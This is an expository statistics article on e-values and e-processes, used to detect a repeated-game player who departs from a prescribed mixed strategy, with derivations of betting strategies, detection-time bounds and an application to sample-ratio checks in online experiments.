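These ideas remained a small part of sequential analysis until around 2017, when several general methods for composite nulls appeared. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk rebuilt probability theory on betting games in two books, published in 2001 and 2019. Peter Grünwald, Rianne de Heide and Wouter Koolen developed e-values for researchers who decide whether to run another study after seeing the last one. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* dates the terms "e-value" and "e-process" to about 2020.

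### Comparison with p-values, likelihood ratios and Bayes factors

An observer can turn an e-value into a p-value by taking its reciprocal, so an e-value of 20 gives a p-value of 0.05. Taking the reciprocal of an ordinary p-value does not give an e-value, because that reciprocal has an infinite expectation under the null. A valid conversion needs a *calibrator*, such as 1/(2√p), which turns a p-value of 0.05 into an e-value of only 2.2. With this calibrator, an e-value of 20 requires a p-value of 0.000625. Calibration also loses evidence compared with a bet designed for the problem. In the running example, 60 heads in 100 rounds have a one-sided p-value of 0.028, which the calibrator turns into an e-value of about 3, while the direct bet on 0.6/0.4 gives 7.5.

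The greatest practical difference concerns *optional continuation*, the decision to collect more data because of what the data so far show. Chugg and colleagues imagine that researchers run a trial with 50 patients and get a p-value of 0.1. The result is promising, so their boss pays for another 30 patients. The researchers can't pool the patients and calculate a new p-value, or use standard formulas to combine two p-values, because both methods are valid only if the researchers would have collected the second batch whatever the first one showed.

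In a second version of the story, the boss stops the trial after all, but the p-value is still invalid. If a different result from the first 50 patients would have led to a longer trial, that alone changes the error rate. Researchers often cannot know what they would have done had the result been different.

We can multiply the e-values from successive observers. If one observer watches a player for 100 rounds and gets an e-value of 7.5, and a second then watches another 100 and gets 3, the combined evidence is 22.5, enough to reject at the 5% level. The product is valid regardless of why the second observer joined in or which bet that observer used, because each e-value has an expectation of at most 1 given everything that came before.

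E-values from the same rounds cannot simply be multiplied. If two observers both hold the ticket that pays 1.2 or 0.8, the product is 1.44 or 0.64, which averages 1.04 under honest play, above the limit of 1 for an e-value. The average of the e-values is valid however they depend on each other. An observer who does not know which action the player favours can therefore put half the stake on heads and half on tails. At worst this halves the evidence, so the bet on the right side may have to reach 40 for the total to reach 20. P-values that may depend on each other can be combined by taking twice their average.

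A likelihood ratio between two fully specified strategies is an e-process, but the *generalised* likelihood ratio, which uses the strategy that best fits the data as its numerator after seeing the data, is not. After a single round, the best-fitting strategy is the one that always plays the observed action, so the ratio against a fair coin is 1/0.5 = 2 whichever action comes up. A player who did use a fair coin would therefore always appear to have produced evidence against themselves.

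A *Bayes factor* is a likelihood ratio in which each hypothesis is replaced by an average of its distributions, weighted by a prior. When a player has agreed on p, the null contains only p and needs no averaging, so the Bayes factor is an e-process as long as the prior over deviations doesn't depend on the data. An observer who rejects when it reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false rejection. With a composite null this bound usually fails, because the Bayes factor's expectation is 1 only on average over the null's prior and may be higher for some distributions in the null.

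E-values also allow some freedom in choosing α after seeing the data. Suppose an observer who planned to test at 0.05 sees an e-value of 150 and decides to report a rejection at 0.01. Ordinary p-values do not permit this change, but e-values still bound the expected loss. If a false accusation at level α incurs a loss of 1/α, the expected loss is at most 1, however the observer chooses α. This holds because the observer rejects only when the e-value is at least 1/α, so the loss never exceeds the e-value.

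The bettor does not need a realistic theory of how the player deviates. Chugg and colleagues give the example of Ryabko and Monarev, who tested random number generators by compressing their output with ordinary software. If the null is a fair coin, the number of bits saved is the base-2 logarithm of an e-value, so saving 10 bits gives an e-value of about 1,000. The saving is evidence that the output is not random, even if the generator works nothing like the compression software.

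A small e-value is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that the player is honest or that the observer made the wrong bet. An observer who bets on heads will lose steadily against a player who uses 0.4/0.6, although this player deviates just as far as one who uses 0.6/0.4. Two observers can also get different e-values from the same record if they bet differently. Chugg and colleagues, two of whom helped to develop e-values, accept this as a drawback but note that p-values depend on the choice of test and Bayes factors on the prior. Players who agree on a mixed strategy can avoid the problem by also agreeing on the bet.

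### The loss of power at a fixed sample size

The main objection to e-values is that they require more extreme data to reject. Suppose the observer looks only once, after 100 rounds, with α = 0.05. A one-sided fixed-sample test rejects at 59 heads or more, and it detects the 0.6/0.4 player about 62% of the time. The bet on 0.6/0.4 reaches 20 only at 63 heads or more, which happens to this player about 31% of the time. It also happens to 0.6% of honest players, well below the permitted 5%.

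This comparison leaves out some of the benefits of monitoring every round. An observer who checks the evidence after each round also catches players whose evidence passed 20 earlier and then fell back, which raises the detection rate by round 100 to roughly 40%. If the player has not failed the test by then, the observer can keep monitoring, whereas the fixed-sample test is over. The fixed-sample test is still the better choice when everyone knows that play will end after 100 rounds.

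When a test must stay valid over an unlimited horizon, its rejection threshold, measured in standard errors, rises slowly with the number of observations. By a formula that Ramdas and colleagues give for normally distributed data, a common anytime-valid test at the 5% level rejects when the average lies 3.3 standard errors from its expected value after 100 observations, 3.9 after 10,000 and 4.5 after a million. A test with a single planned look needs 1.96. The threshold has to grow because of the law of the iterated logarithm.

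The low power also comes from the choice of bet, not from e-values as such. A single bet that pays 22.6 if heads comes up at least 59 times in 100 rounds, and nothing otherwise, has an expected payout of 1 under honest play, so its payout is an e-value. This bet has the same 62% power as the fixed-sample test. But if the player shows 58 heads, the observer loses everything and has nothing to bet in round 101. With the same 58 heads, the round-by-round bet on 0.6/0.4 leaves a wealth of 3.3.

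A tester who may continue indefinitely wants wealth to grow steadily. The usual criterion is the expected logarithm of wealth, because the payouts multiply. Against a known alternative q, the likelihood ratio q/p maximises this criterion, and log-wealth grows on average by the KL divergence KL(q‖p) per round.

A riskier ticket that pays 1.5 on heads and 0.5 on tails has a higher average payout against the 0.6/0.4 player, 1.10 compared with 1.04. Yet its average logarithm is −0.034, so an observer who keeps reinvesting in it will almost certainly see their wealth shrink toward zero, even though the player is deviating in the suspected direction. Chugg and colleagues concede that statisticians agree less on using the average logarithm as a criterion here than on using power for ordinary tests. The average logarithm criterion also doesn't specify how to bet when q is unknown, as it is for an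 observer who sees only the player's actions.

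## Building an e-process for a prescribed mixed strategy

An observer who knew the player's actual strategy q would know exactly how to bet. Real observers don't know q, but an observer who does is the standard for methods that have to learn q from the player's actions.

### Betting when the deviation is known

If every ticket pays the likelihood ratio q(a)/p(a), the actions A₁, A₂ and so on bring the observer's wealth after t rounds to

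Mₜ = q(A₁)/p(A₁) · q(A₂)/p(A₂) · … · q(Aₜ)/p(Aₜ).

Against an honest player, each ticket pays on average

Σₐ p(a) · q(a)/p(a) = Σₐ q(a) = 1,

so the price is fair and Mₜ is a test martingale. In the running example, k heads in n rounds bring the wealth to 1.2ᵏ · 0.8ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

To see why this is the best bet, suppose the observer bets on some other strategy r while the player uses q. The ticket then pays r(a)/p(a), which equals q(a)/p(a) multiplied by r(a)/q(a). Taking logarithms and averaging over the player's actions gives the growth of log-wealth per round:

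Σₐ q(a) · ln( r(a)/p(a) ) = KL(q‖p) − KL(q‖r).

The last term is the penalty for betting on the wrong strategy. It is never negative, because ln x is at most x − 1, and it is zero only when r = q. Every fair bet against p has the form r/p, so betting on q gives the fastest growth in log-wealth, KL(q‖p) per round.

Choosing the bet that maximizes the average logarithm of the payoff is called the *Kelly criterion*, after J. L. Kelly, who proposed it in 1956 for betting and investment. The ticket that pays 1.2 or 0.8 is equivalent to staking 20% of the wealth on heads at even odds. Underestimating a deviation is safer than overestimating it. Against the 0.6/0.4 player, an observer who stakes only 10% (a bet on 0.55) still gets three quarters of the maximum growth, while one who stakes 40% (a bet on 0.7) loses an average of 0.0024 in log-wealth per round.

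*Hypothesis testing with e-values* shows that if a ticket pays more than 1 on average under q, the observer can always make their wealth grow by holding back part of it. Putting everything into the ticket that pays 1.5 on heads and 0.5 on tails is an oversized bet that ruins the observer. The best possible bet is to put 40% of the wealth into this ticket and hold back 60%, which gives combined payouts of 1.2 on heads and 0.8 on tails.

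By the law of large numbers, the log-wealth divided by the number of rounds converges to KL(q‖p) if the player keeps using q. The same book proves that, when the player uses q, no e-process has a higher long-run growth rate or a higher expected log-wealth at any stopping time that is sure to arrive.

The book also justifies using the average logarithm by setting two conditions on any ranking of bets. First, the ranking of two bets should not depend on the observer's current wealth. Second, if endlessly repeating the lower-ranked bet is sure to push wealth past any threshold, repeating the higher-ranked bet should do so too. Only the average logarithm, or an increasing function of it, satisfies both conditions. The second condition concerns the long run, so an observer who knows that play will end soon has good reason to reject it.

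The weakness of this e-process is that it depends on a correct guess. The bet on 0.6/0.4 makes money in the long run only if the player chooses heads more than 55% of the time, so it will almost certainly lose nearly everything against a player who uses 0.54/0.46.

### Spreading the stake over many deviations

An observer who does not know q can divide the stake among many possible strategies. The observer keeps each share in a separate pot and bets it on its own strategy in every round. The evidence is the total in all the pots, called a *mixture*. All the bets are fair, so the total is again a test martingale.

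The shares resemble a Bayesian prior, and statisticians usually call them one, but Ramdas and colleagues stress that the shares don't have to express the observer's beliefs. They only describe how the money is divided. The idea appears in Ville's 1939 work, and Wald and Robbins later used it.

Suppose a player who should mix 0.5/0.5 shows eight heads in ten rounds. For every 1 the observer put in, the pot for a heads probability of 0.8 now holds 6.9, the pot for 0.6 holds 2.8, and the pot for 0.2 holds 0.002. Most of the wealth is now in the pots whose strategies fit the record, even though the observer has not moved any money between pots.

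If the observer put a share w of the stake on the player's actual strategy, the total is always at least w times what an observer who knew q would have. With a list of ten candidates and equal shares, not knowing which one is right can therefore never reduce the evidence by more than a factor of ten. But a player can choose any proportion, not just one on the list. The simplest way to cover them all is to spread the stake evenly over every probability of heads θ between 0 and 1, which is a *uniform prior*. With two equally likely actions, the total after k heads in n rounds is

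Mₙ = 2ⁿ · ∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ = 2ⁿ · k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!.

For eight heads in ten rounds this is 1,024 · 8! · 2!/11! = 2.07.

### Estimating the deviation from earlier rounds

The alternative is to keep all the money together and bet each round on an estimate of q. The result is a *plug-in e-process*. Capitaine and colleagues use one in their test, which works as follows:

1. Before each round, count how often the player has taken each action so far.
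2. Estimate the probability of each action as (count + 1)/(rounds + K), where "rounds" is the number of rounds already played and K is the number of actions.
3. When the player acts, divide the estimate for the chosen action by its prescribed probability, and multiply the evidence by the result.
4. Reject the null if the evidence has reached 1/α. Otherwise return to the first step.

The table works through a record of eight heads and two tails, with a prescribed strategy of 0.5/0.5.

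| Round | Action | Estimate for that action | Multiply by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | heads | 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 3 | tails | 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | heads | 3/5 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 5 | heads | 4/6 | 1.33 | 1.07 |
| 6 | heads | 5/7 | 1.43 | 1.52 |
| 7 | tails | 2/8 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 8 | heads | 6/9 | 1.33 | 1.02 |
| 9 | heads | 7/10 | 1.40 | 1.42 |
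| 10 | heads | 8/11 | 1.45 | 2.07 |

The proof that this is a martingale under the null is short. Let q̂ₜ(a) be the estimate for round t. It depends only on earlier rounds, so by the time the player acts it is a fixed set of numbers that add up to 1. An honest player takes action a with probability p(a) whatever happened before, so the expected multiplier is

Σₐ p(a) · q̂ₜ(a)/p(a) = Σₐ q̂ₜ(a) = 1.

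The expected evidence after round t, given the past, therefore equals the evidence after round t − 1. Since the evidence starts at 1 and is never negative, Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false accusation to α. This limit holds even if the estimates are poor, although poor estimates make the test slower to detect a deviation.

The estimate must leave out the current round. Otherwise the method would fail in the same way as the generalised likelihood ratio, with the evidence rising to 1.33 in round 1 whichever action the player took.

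Adding 1 to each count also matters because, with raw frequencies, the estimate for an action the player has not yet taken would be zero, and the observer would lose everything the first time the player took it. A single early tails would then prevent the test from ever detecting a player who went on to play heads 90% of the time.

### Why the two methods agree

The plug-in method and the uniform mixture give the same value for every record, including 2.07 for eight heads in ten rounds. Whenever heads comes up, the numerator of its estimate is one more than the number of earlier heads, so the numerators for heads run from 1 to k. Those for tails run from 1 to n − k, and the denominators run from 2 to n + 1. The product of the estimates is therefore k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, which is the value of the integral in the mixture. Dividing by 1/2ⁿ, the probability that an honest player produces the record,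 gives the same formula as before.

The order of the actions has dropped out, so strict alternation looks as innocent to this e-process as a fair coin.

The two agree because (count + 1)/(rounds + K) is the average strategy across all the pots, weighted by the money each one holds at that point. A ticket's payout is proportional to the probability it assigns to the action, so a bet on the average strategy pays exactly what the separate pots pay in total. This doesn't hold for every kind of data. With normally distributed observations, for example, betting on the average of the pots' means gives a different e-process from the mixture.

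Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, give the general formula for any number of actions and any prescribed strategy. With a uniform prior and nₐ for the number of times the player took action a, it is

Mₙ = (K − 1)! · Πₐ nₐ! / (n + K − 1)! · Πₐ p(a)^(−nₐ),

where Πₐ stands for the product over all actions. They arrive at it as a Bayes factor and also give a round-by-round version, which for this prior is the calculation in the table. The test in *Test-then-Punish* is thus a special case of theirs.

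With two actions, the formula has another reading. A uniform mixture treats all the possible numbers of heads, from 0 to n, as equally likely, so each has probability 1/(n + 1). The evidence compares this with the probability under honest play:

Mₙ = 1 / ( (n + 1) · P₀(exactly k heads) ).

For example, an honest player shows exactly 60 heads in 100 rounds with probability 1.08%, while the mixture gives this count probability 1/101, or 0.99%, so the evidence is their ratio, 0.91. This result counts very slightly in the player's favour, even though a one-sided fixed-sample test would reject at the 5% level, because the observer put most of the stake on much larger deviations. Reaching evidence of 20 after 100 rounds requires at least 66 heads (or 66 tails) with the mixture, compared with 63 heads with the direct bet on 0.6/0.4.

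The test detects large deviations quickly. If the player always repeats the same action, the evidence after n rounds is 2ⁿ/(n + 1). This is 16 after seven rounds and 28.4 after eight, so the test rejects in round 8 for α = 0.05. It rejects in round 11 for α = 0.01 and in round 14 for α = 0.001. An observer who knew in advance which action the player would repeat could double the evidence every round and reject in rounds 5, 7 and 10, respectively. In rock-paper-scissors with equal prescribed probabilities, if the player always chooses rock, the test rejects in round 6 for α = 0.05.

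An action with zero probability under the prescribed strategy makes the e-process infinite, because the observer divides a positive estimate of the action's probability by zero. An e-value may be infinite in this case because outcomes with probability zero under the null don't affect its expectation.

However, treating forbidden actions this way can weaken the test. Capitaine and colleagues count every action open to the player in K, including those with probability zero under p. Part of the stake then goes on actions that an honest player never takes, so the process is a supermartingale that loses money on average. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player should mix rock and paper evenly. If the player never chooses scissors, including it in K divides the evidence after n rounds by (n + 2)/2, which is 51 after 100 rounds. It is better to count only the actions in the support and reject outright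 if the player takes any other, which does not increase the risk of a false accusation.

### The price of not knowing q

To measure the observer's loss, we compare the mixture with its most successful pot, which bets on the observed frequency k/n. After 60 heads in 100 rounds, this is the 0.6/0.4 pot, where a stake of 1 has grown to 7.5. The same stake in the mixture is now worth 0.91, so the loss is a factor of 8.2.

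The loss grows with the number of rounds. By Stirling's approximation for factorials, the mixture is approximately the wealth of the best pot multiplied by

√( 2π · (k/n) · (1 − k/n) / n ).

Its logarithm contains the term −½ · ln n, and the rest depends only on the observed frequency. For K actions, the same calculation gives a loss in log-evidence of roughly

(K − 1)/2 · ln n.

Intuitively, a longer record is consistent with a narrower range of strategies. With two actions, only strategies within about 1/√n of the observed frequency still fit the record well after n rounds, and the observer originally put only about that fraction of the stake on them. With K actions there are K − 1 proportions to learn, since the last follows from the others, and each contributes a factor of about 1/√n.

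The rule omits a constant, which can be large. If ten actions come up equally often over 1,000 rounds, the rule gives a loss of 31.1, but the exact loss is 21.6. The dependence on K still matters in practice. An observer who groups similar actions before play begins has fewer proportions to learn, but will miss any shift between actions in the same group.

For a fixed deviation, the log-evidence lost by not knowing q matters less as n grows, because the loss grows with ln n while the total grows with n. The table shows the average log-evidence against the 0.6/0.4 player, using Stirling's approximation where q is unknown. Rejection at the 5% level requires log-evidence of at least ln 20, or about 3.0.

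| Rounds | Observer knows q | Observer uses the uniform mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 20.1 | 17.4 |
| 10,000 | 201 | 197 |

Early estimates are so noisy that bets based on them lose on average, and the average log-evidence stays below zero for about the first 70 rounds. This early loss delays detection most when the deviation is small, because the evidence then takes much longer to recover.

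Lindon and Malek prove that, for any fixed q other than p, the log-evidence divided by n converges to KL(q‖p), the same growth rate as when the observer knows q. The test is therefore certain to reject eventually, but the result doesn't show how long that will take. Lindon and Malek assume that the player keeps to one strategy, as do Capitaine and colleagues in their result on detection.

### Choosing a different prior

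A uniform prior is a poor choice when the prescribed strategy is very uneven. Suppose a player should choose between two actions with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. The first estimate is 1/2 for each action, so if the player takes the rare action in round 1, the evidence jumps to 0.5/0.01 = 50 and the player fails immediately at α = 0.05. The guarantee still holds, since this happens to only 1% of honest players, but it is strange to accuse someone because of a single permitted action.

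Lindon and Malek expect most real departures from p to be small, and suggest a prior concentrated around p. In the plug-in version, the estimate becomes

(count + c · p(a)) / (rounds + c),

where the observer chooses c in advance. It is as if the observer had already watched c rounds of perfectly honest play. The first bet is then on p itself, which leaves the evidence at 1 whichever action comes up. Larger values of c keep later bets closer to p for longer.

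Another common choice is the *Jeffreys prior*, which adds ½ to each count instead of 1. It puts more of the stake on strategies that almost always or almost never use an action. The table compares several bets when the prescribed strategy is 0.5/0.5.

| How the observer bets | Evidence after 60 heads in 100 rounds | Round in which a player who always shows heads fails (α = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on 0.6/0.4 | 7.5 | 17 |
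| Half on 0.6/0.4, half on 0.4/0.6 | 3.7 | 21 |
| Concentrated prior, c = 100 | 1.9 | 29 |
| Uniform over probabilities of heads from 0.5 to 1 | 1.8 | 7 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.91 | 8 |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.60 | 7 |

The bets that work best against a small deviation are slow to detect a large one. This tradeoff is usually worthwhile in a repeated game, because any of these bets detects a player who always shows heads within 30 rounds, whereas the 0.6/0.4 player may go undetected for hundreds. The one-sided bets do well here only because the player favours heads, and the observer must choose among the bets before play begins.

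### The same test in online experiments

Lindon and Malek developed their test for online experiments, in which a website should randomly assign each visitor to one of several versions with fixed probabilities. Checking that it does so is the same problem as checking that a player follows a mixed strategy. If the counts do not fit the probabilities (a *sample ratio mismatch*), the experiment probably has a bug. Engineers usually look for a mismatch with a chi-squared test after collecting all the data, when the bug may already have ruined the results.

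In one of their simulations, the prescribed probabilities are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 and the actual ones are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The test rejects at the 5% level after 144 visitors. This run was lucky, because even an observer who knew the actual probabilities would have had an average log-evidence of 3.3 by then, just above the 3.0 needed to reject.

They also report a case from a large streaming company that was trying out a new software release on some of its users. If the new release works as well as the old one, the probability that the next successful video start comes from a given group is set by the assignment ratio. A bug that affected about 60% of devices reduced the new release's share of successful starts, and the test detected this in less than a second. Such speed depends on a large effect and a high rate of data, whereas a player in a repeated game produces only one action per round.

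The observer can also use the test to estimate how far the player's proportions are from the prescribed ones. The observer runs it against every possible mixed strategy, using the same record and a uniform prior, and keeps the strategies it has not rejected. If the player uses a fixed strategy, the sets kept after each round form a confidence sequence for that strategy, at the 95% level when α = 0.05.

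After 60 heads in 100 rounds, the set contains probabilities of heads from about 0.44 to 0.75. A standard 95% confidence interval, which is valid only for a single planned look, would run from 0.50 to 0.70. An observer who tolerates any probability between 0.45 and 0.55 can wait until the set no longer overlaps that range before accusing the player.

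## How the significance level sets the time to detection

An observer who lowers α makes false accusations rarer but takes longer to catch a deviator. Suppose the player uses the same strategy q in every round, and the observer knows q and bets on it. The log-evidence then grows by KL(q‖p) per round on average, and the test rejects when it reaches ln(1/α). The expected detection time is therefore about

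ln(1/α) / KL(q‖p).

In the running example with α = 0.05, this is 2.996/0.0201, or 149 rounds.

### Wald's identity

*Wald's identity* shows that dividing the threshold by the average growth gives the average time. This holds even though the test always stops just after heads, which makes the rounds before detection an atypical sample of the player's actions. If independent rounds each add an amount with mean μ to a running total, and τ is a stopping time with a finite mean, then the expected total at τ is μ · E[τ].

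To prove this, write the total as a sum over all rounds, counting round t only if the test is still running when that round begins. Whether it is still running depends only on rounds 1 to t − 1, which are independent of the amount round t adds. Round t therefore contributes μ · P(τ ≥ t) on average, and summing P(τ ≥ t) over all rounds gives E[τ]. The identity fails for stopping rules that depend on future rounds, such as stopping just before the first tails.

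Let L_τ be the log-evidence at detection. By Wald's identity, its average is KL(q‖p) · E[τ] when the player uses q. It is at least ln(1/α), and it can exceed this by no more than one heads adds, which is ln 1.2 = 0.182. Hence

ln(1/α) / KL(q‖p) ≤ E[τ] ≤ (ln(1/α) + 0.182) / KL(q‖p),

which puts the expected detection time at α = 0.05 between 148.8 and 157.8 rounds.

The identity requires E[τ] to be finite, which needs a separate proof. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove it for deviations from an even mix of two outcomes. They stop the test at τ or at round n, whichever comes first. The log-evidence is then never more than one step above the threshold, so the expected number of rounds stays below the upper bound for every n. Letting n grow gives the same bound for E[τ].

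The *overshoot* is the amount by which the evidence passes the threshold. In the running example it averages about 0.08, which adds roughly four rounds and brings the expected detection time to about 153. Overshoot matters more when the prescribed strategy contains a rare action. If the prescribed probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 but the player uses 0.89 and 0.11, each rare action multiplies the evidence by 11, and the same two limits are 17.7 and 31.9 rounds. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) addresses this loss. One remedy is to bet less near the threshold, as described earlier.

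### Why no test can be faster on average

No other test with the same α that is sure to detect q can have an expected detection time below ln(1/α)/KL(q‖p). To see why, take any such test and let τ be the round in which it rejects. The test may use any rule at all, but we can still calculate the likelihood ratio M_τ of the record at that point. Each record that leads to rejection is M_τ times as likely under q as under p. Adding up the probabilities of these records under honest play gives

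P₀(τ < ∞) ≥ E_q[1/M_τ],

with equality if q gives positive probability to every action in the support of p. The left side is at most α. On the right, 1/M_τ is e^(−L_τ), where L_τ is now ln M_τ. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average (*Jensen's inequality*), so, using Wald's identity in the last step,

α ≥ E_q[e^(−L_τ)] ≥ e^(−E_q[L_τ]) = e^(−KL(q‖p) · E_q[τ]).

Taking logarithms gives E_q[τ] ≥ ln(1/α)/KL(q‖p). If the test's expected detection time is infinite, there is nothing to prove.

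Agrawal and colleagues prove this lower bound for any null hypothesis, assuming only that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution. If the null contains several distributions, the divergence in the formula is the smallest one between q and any of them. Tolerating small deviations therefore raises the bound. An observer who accepts any probability of heads up to 0.55 has to distinguish 0.6 from 0.55, for which the divergence is only 0.0051. The bound for the same player rises from 149 rounds to 588.

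The only way to lower the average further is to give up the certainty of detection. Wald's 1945 *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT) also monitors the likelihood ratio, but it rejects the null at an upper threshold and accepts it at a lower one. For error probabilities of 5% each, Wald's approximate thresholds are 19 and 1/19. In the running example, this test takes about 132 rounds on average against the deviator and 130 against an honest player, roughly half as many as a fixed-sample test with the same error probabilities. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same Type I error and power has a smaller expected sample size.

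An inspector who has to accept or reject a batch of goods needs both thresholds. In a repeated game, players who find no evidence of cheating keep playing, so they can drop the lower threshold. Detection then takes about 17 rounds longer on average, but the test can no longer wrongly clear a deviator early on.

### Detection times in the running example

The table gives the expected detection times for the player who should mix 0.5/0.5 but uses 0.6/0.4. The second column is ln(1/α)/KL(q‖p), which leaves out the four or so rounds of overshoot. The third column is for the plug-in e-process, which has to learn q from the player's actions. It gives the approximate round at which the average log-evidence reaches the threshold.

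| α | Observer knows q | Plug-in e-process |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 149 | about 250 |
| 0.01 | 229 | about 340 |
| 0.001 | 343 | about 460 |

The time to detection depends on the logarithm of α, so extra protection for honest players adds relatively few rounds. Each tenfold cut in α adds ln 10/0.0201, or 114 rounds, if the observer knows q. Even at a false accusation rate of one in a million, detection takes only 686 rounds on average. The best significance level in a game also depends on the players' payoffs and patience.

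The size of the deviation affects the detection time much more than the significance level does. If the player uses 0.55/0.45, the divergence falls to 0.0050, and the expected time at α = 0.05 for an observer who knows q rises to 598 rounds, four times as long. With the plug-in process it rises to about 1,160 rounds, more than four times as long, because the evidence lost to estimating q also grows with the number of rounds. If the player uses 0.7/0.3, an observer who knows q needs about 36 rounds and the plug-in process needs about 53.

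The observer can avoid many of the extra rounds needed to learn the player's strategy by guessing the size of the deviation. If the observer splits the stake equally between 0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6, detection takes about 183 rounds, only 34 more than if the observer knew which action the player favours.

### A guarantee when q is unknown

Lindon and Malek show that the log-evidence grows at rate KL(q‖p) in the long run, but this does not by itself bound the expected detection time. Agrawal and colleagues give an example, using normally distributed data, of a test with the right growth rate but an infinite expected detection time. The observer uses the first data point to choose a waiting period and starts betting only after it ends. The waiting period is always finite, so the test is still certain to reject and its long-run growth rate is unchanged. But the mean waiting period is infinite, which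 makes the expected time to rejection infinite too.

The plug-in process does not have this problem, and a short argument gives an explicit limit. With two actions, its evidence after n rounds is at least 1/(n + 1) times the wealth of an observer who knew q. This holds because the process treats all n + 1 possible numbers of heads as equally likely, and q cannot give the observed number a probability above 1. With K actions, the factor is at least 1/(n + 1)^(K−1). In any single round, the evidence can grow by at most a factor of 1/min p, where min p is the smallest probability in the prescribed strategy. The log-wealth of the observer who knew q, measured when the plug-in test rejects, is therefore at most

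ln(1/α) + ln(1/min p) + (K − 1) · ln(τ + 1).

By Wald's identity, the average of that log-wealth is KL(q‖p) · E[τ]. Jensen's inequality lets us replace τ by its average inside the logarithm, which gives

KL(q‖p) · E[τ] ≤ ln(1/α) + ln(1/min p) + (K − 1) · ln(E[τ] + 1).

(As before, we can show that E[τ] is finite by stopping at round n if the test has not yet rejected.) The argument applies to any fixed q within the support of p. In the running example, the expected detection time is therefore below 492 rounds for α = 0.05, 580 for α = 0.01 and 704 for α = 0.001. These bounds are well above the estimates in the table, but they hold without approximation.

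As α shrinks, ln(1/α) grows faster than the other terms on the right, so the plug-in process takes almost the same time as an observer who knows q. Waudby-Smith, Sandoval and Jordan (2025) prove a similar result for a much wider class of bets in *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests*. In their setting, the observer divides the wealth between two tickets each round. For a two-action player with equal prescribed probabilities, one ticket could pay 2 on heads and the other 2 on tails. The *regret* is the amount by which the observer's log-wealth falls short of the log-wealth from the best fixed division, chosen with hindsight.

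Waudby-Smith and colleagues show that, for small α, the expected detection time is approximately ln(1/α) divided by the best possible growth rate if the regret is guaranteed to become negligible relative to the number of rounds. No test of the same form can improve on this. The uniform mixture and the mixture with the Jeffreys prior both meet the regret condition, because their regret after n rounds is at most ln(n + 1) and ½ · ln(n + 1) + ln 2, respectively. They warn that Online Newton Step, a popular betting algorithm, has no such guarantee and can be slower.

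We can infer little from these results about the significance levels people normally use. At α = 0.05, the plug-in process takes about 1.7 times as long as an observer who knows q. The ratio falls to about 1.3 at α = 0.001 and is still about 1.2 when α is one in a million. Agrawal and colleagues list these finer differences between tests among their open questions. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* devotes only one chapter to sequential testing, partly because its optimality theory is "less well understood".

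### How much detection times vary

An average of 149 rounds does not mean that the observer will usually wait about 149 rounds. When the deviation is small, the standard deviation of the detection time is approximately the average multiplied by

√( 2 / ln(1/α) ).

For α = 0.05 this factor is 0.82, so the standard deviation in the running example is about 120 rounds. The distribution is also skewed. The test can't reject before round 17, even if the deviator plays only heads, but an unlucky observer may wait several hundred rounds.

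The next table compares this spread with the fixed-sample test from earlier, which has 95% power. Both tests check only for too many heads and assume the player uses 0.6/0.4. I calculated the median and the 95% point by treating the log-evidence as a continuous random process with the same drift and variance, and rounded them to the nearest five.

| α | Fixed-sample test | E-process: half of deviators caught by | E-process: average | E-process: 95% caught by |
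|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 265 | 115 | 149 | 390 |
| 0.01 | 388 | 195 | 229 | 525 |
| 0.001 | 553 | 305 | 343 | 700 |

The relative spread of the detection time shrinks as α falls, because a higher threshold takes more rounds to reach and the noise averages out over those rounds. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the log-evidence grows at the best possible long-run rate, the detection time divided by ln(1/α) converges to 1/KL(q‖p) in individual runs. To prove the same for the average detection time, they also require that the growth rate of the log-evidence settles close to that best rate within a finite expected number of rounds.

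False accusations are distributed across rounds in almost the same way as correct detections. In the running example, M_τ is always between 20 and 24, so the probability of accusing an honest player in any given round is between 1/24 and 1/20 of the probability of detecting the deviator in that round. By round 390, the test has caught about 95% of deviators and made about 95% of the false accusations it will ever make. An honest player who has not been accused by then has only about a 0.25% chance of being accused later.

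### When a fixed number of rounds is better

The fixed-sample test is better if the observer knows the size of the deviation and needs a verdict by a certain date. At α = 0.05, it catches 95% of deviators in round 265, when the e-process has caught only about 86%. The e-process needs about 390 rounds to catch 95%. Its average detection time of 149 rounds doesn't show that it is faster, because the 265 rounds are the time needed to catch 95% of deviators, not an average.

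The average matters more if each undetected round does harm. The fixed-sample test detects no deviators before round 265, whereas the e-process detects half of them by about round 115.

If the observer doesn't know q, the comparison is closer. The plug-in process tests for deviations in both directions, and a two-sided fixed-sample test needs about 319 rounds for 95% power at α = 0.05. The plug-in process takes about 250 rounds on average, but many of its detections come after round 319. The fixed-sample test is therefore a reasonable choice for an observer who is confident that any deviation will be about 0.1.

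The plug-in process is more useful when the observer lacks that confidence, because it stops early when the deviation is larger and eventually detects smaller ones that the fixed-sample test would probably miss.

### The bound in "Test-then-Punish"

Capitaine and colleagues need a limit on the detection time that covers every fixed strategy further than ε from p in total variation distance. For the plug-in test, they state that

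E[τ] ≤ 10 · ln(1/α)/ε² + C · (1 + |ln min p|)/ε⁵,

where C is a constant whose value they do not give.

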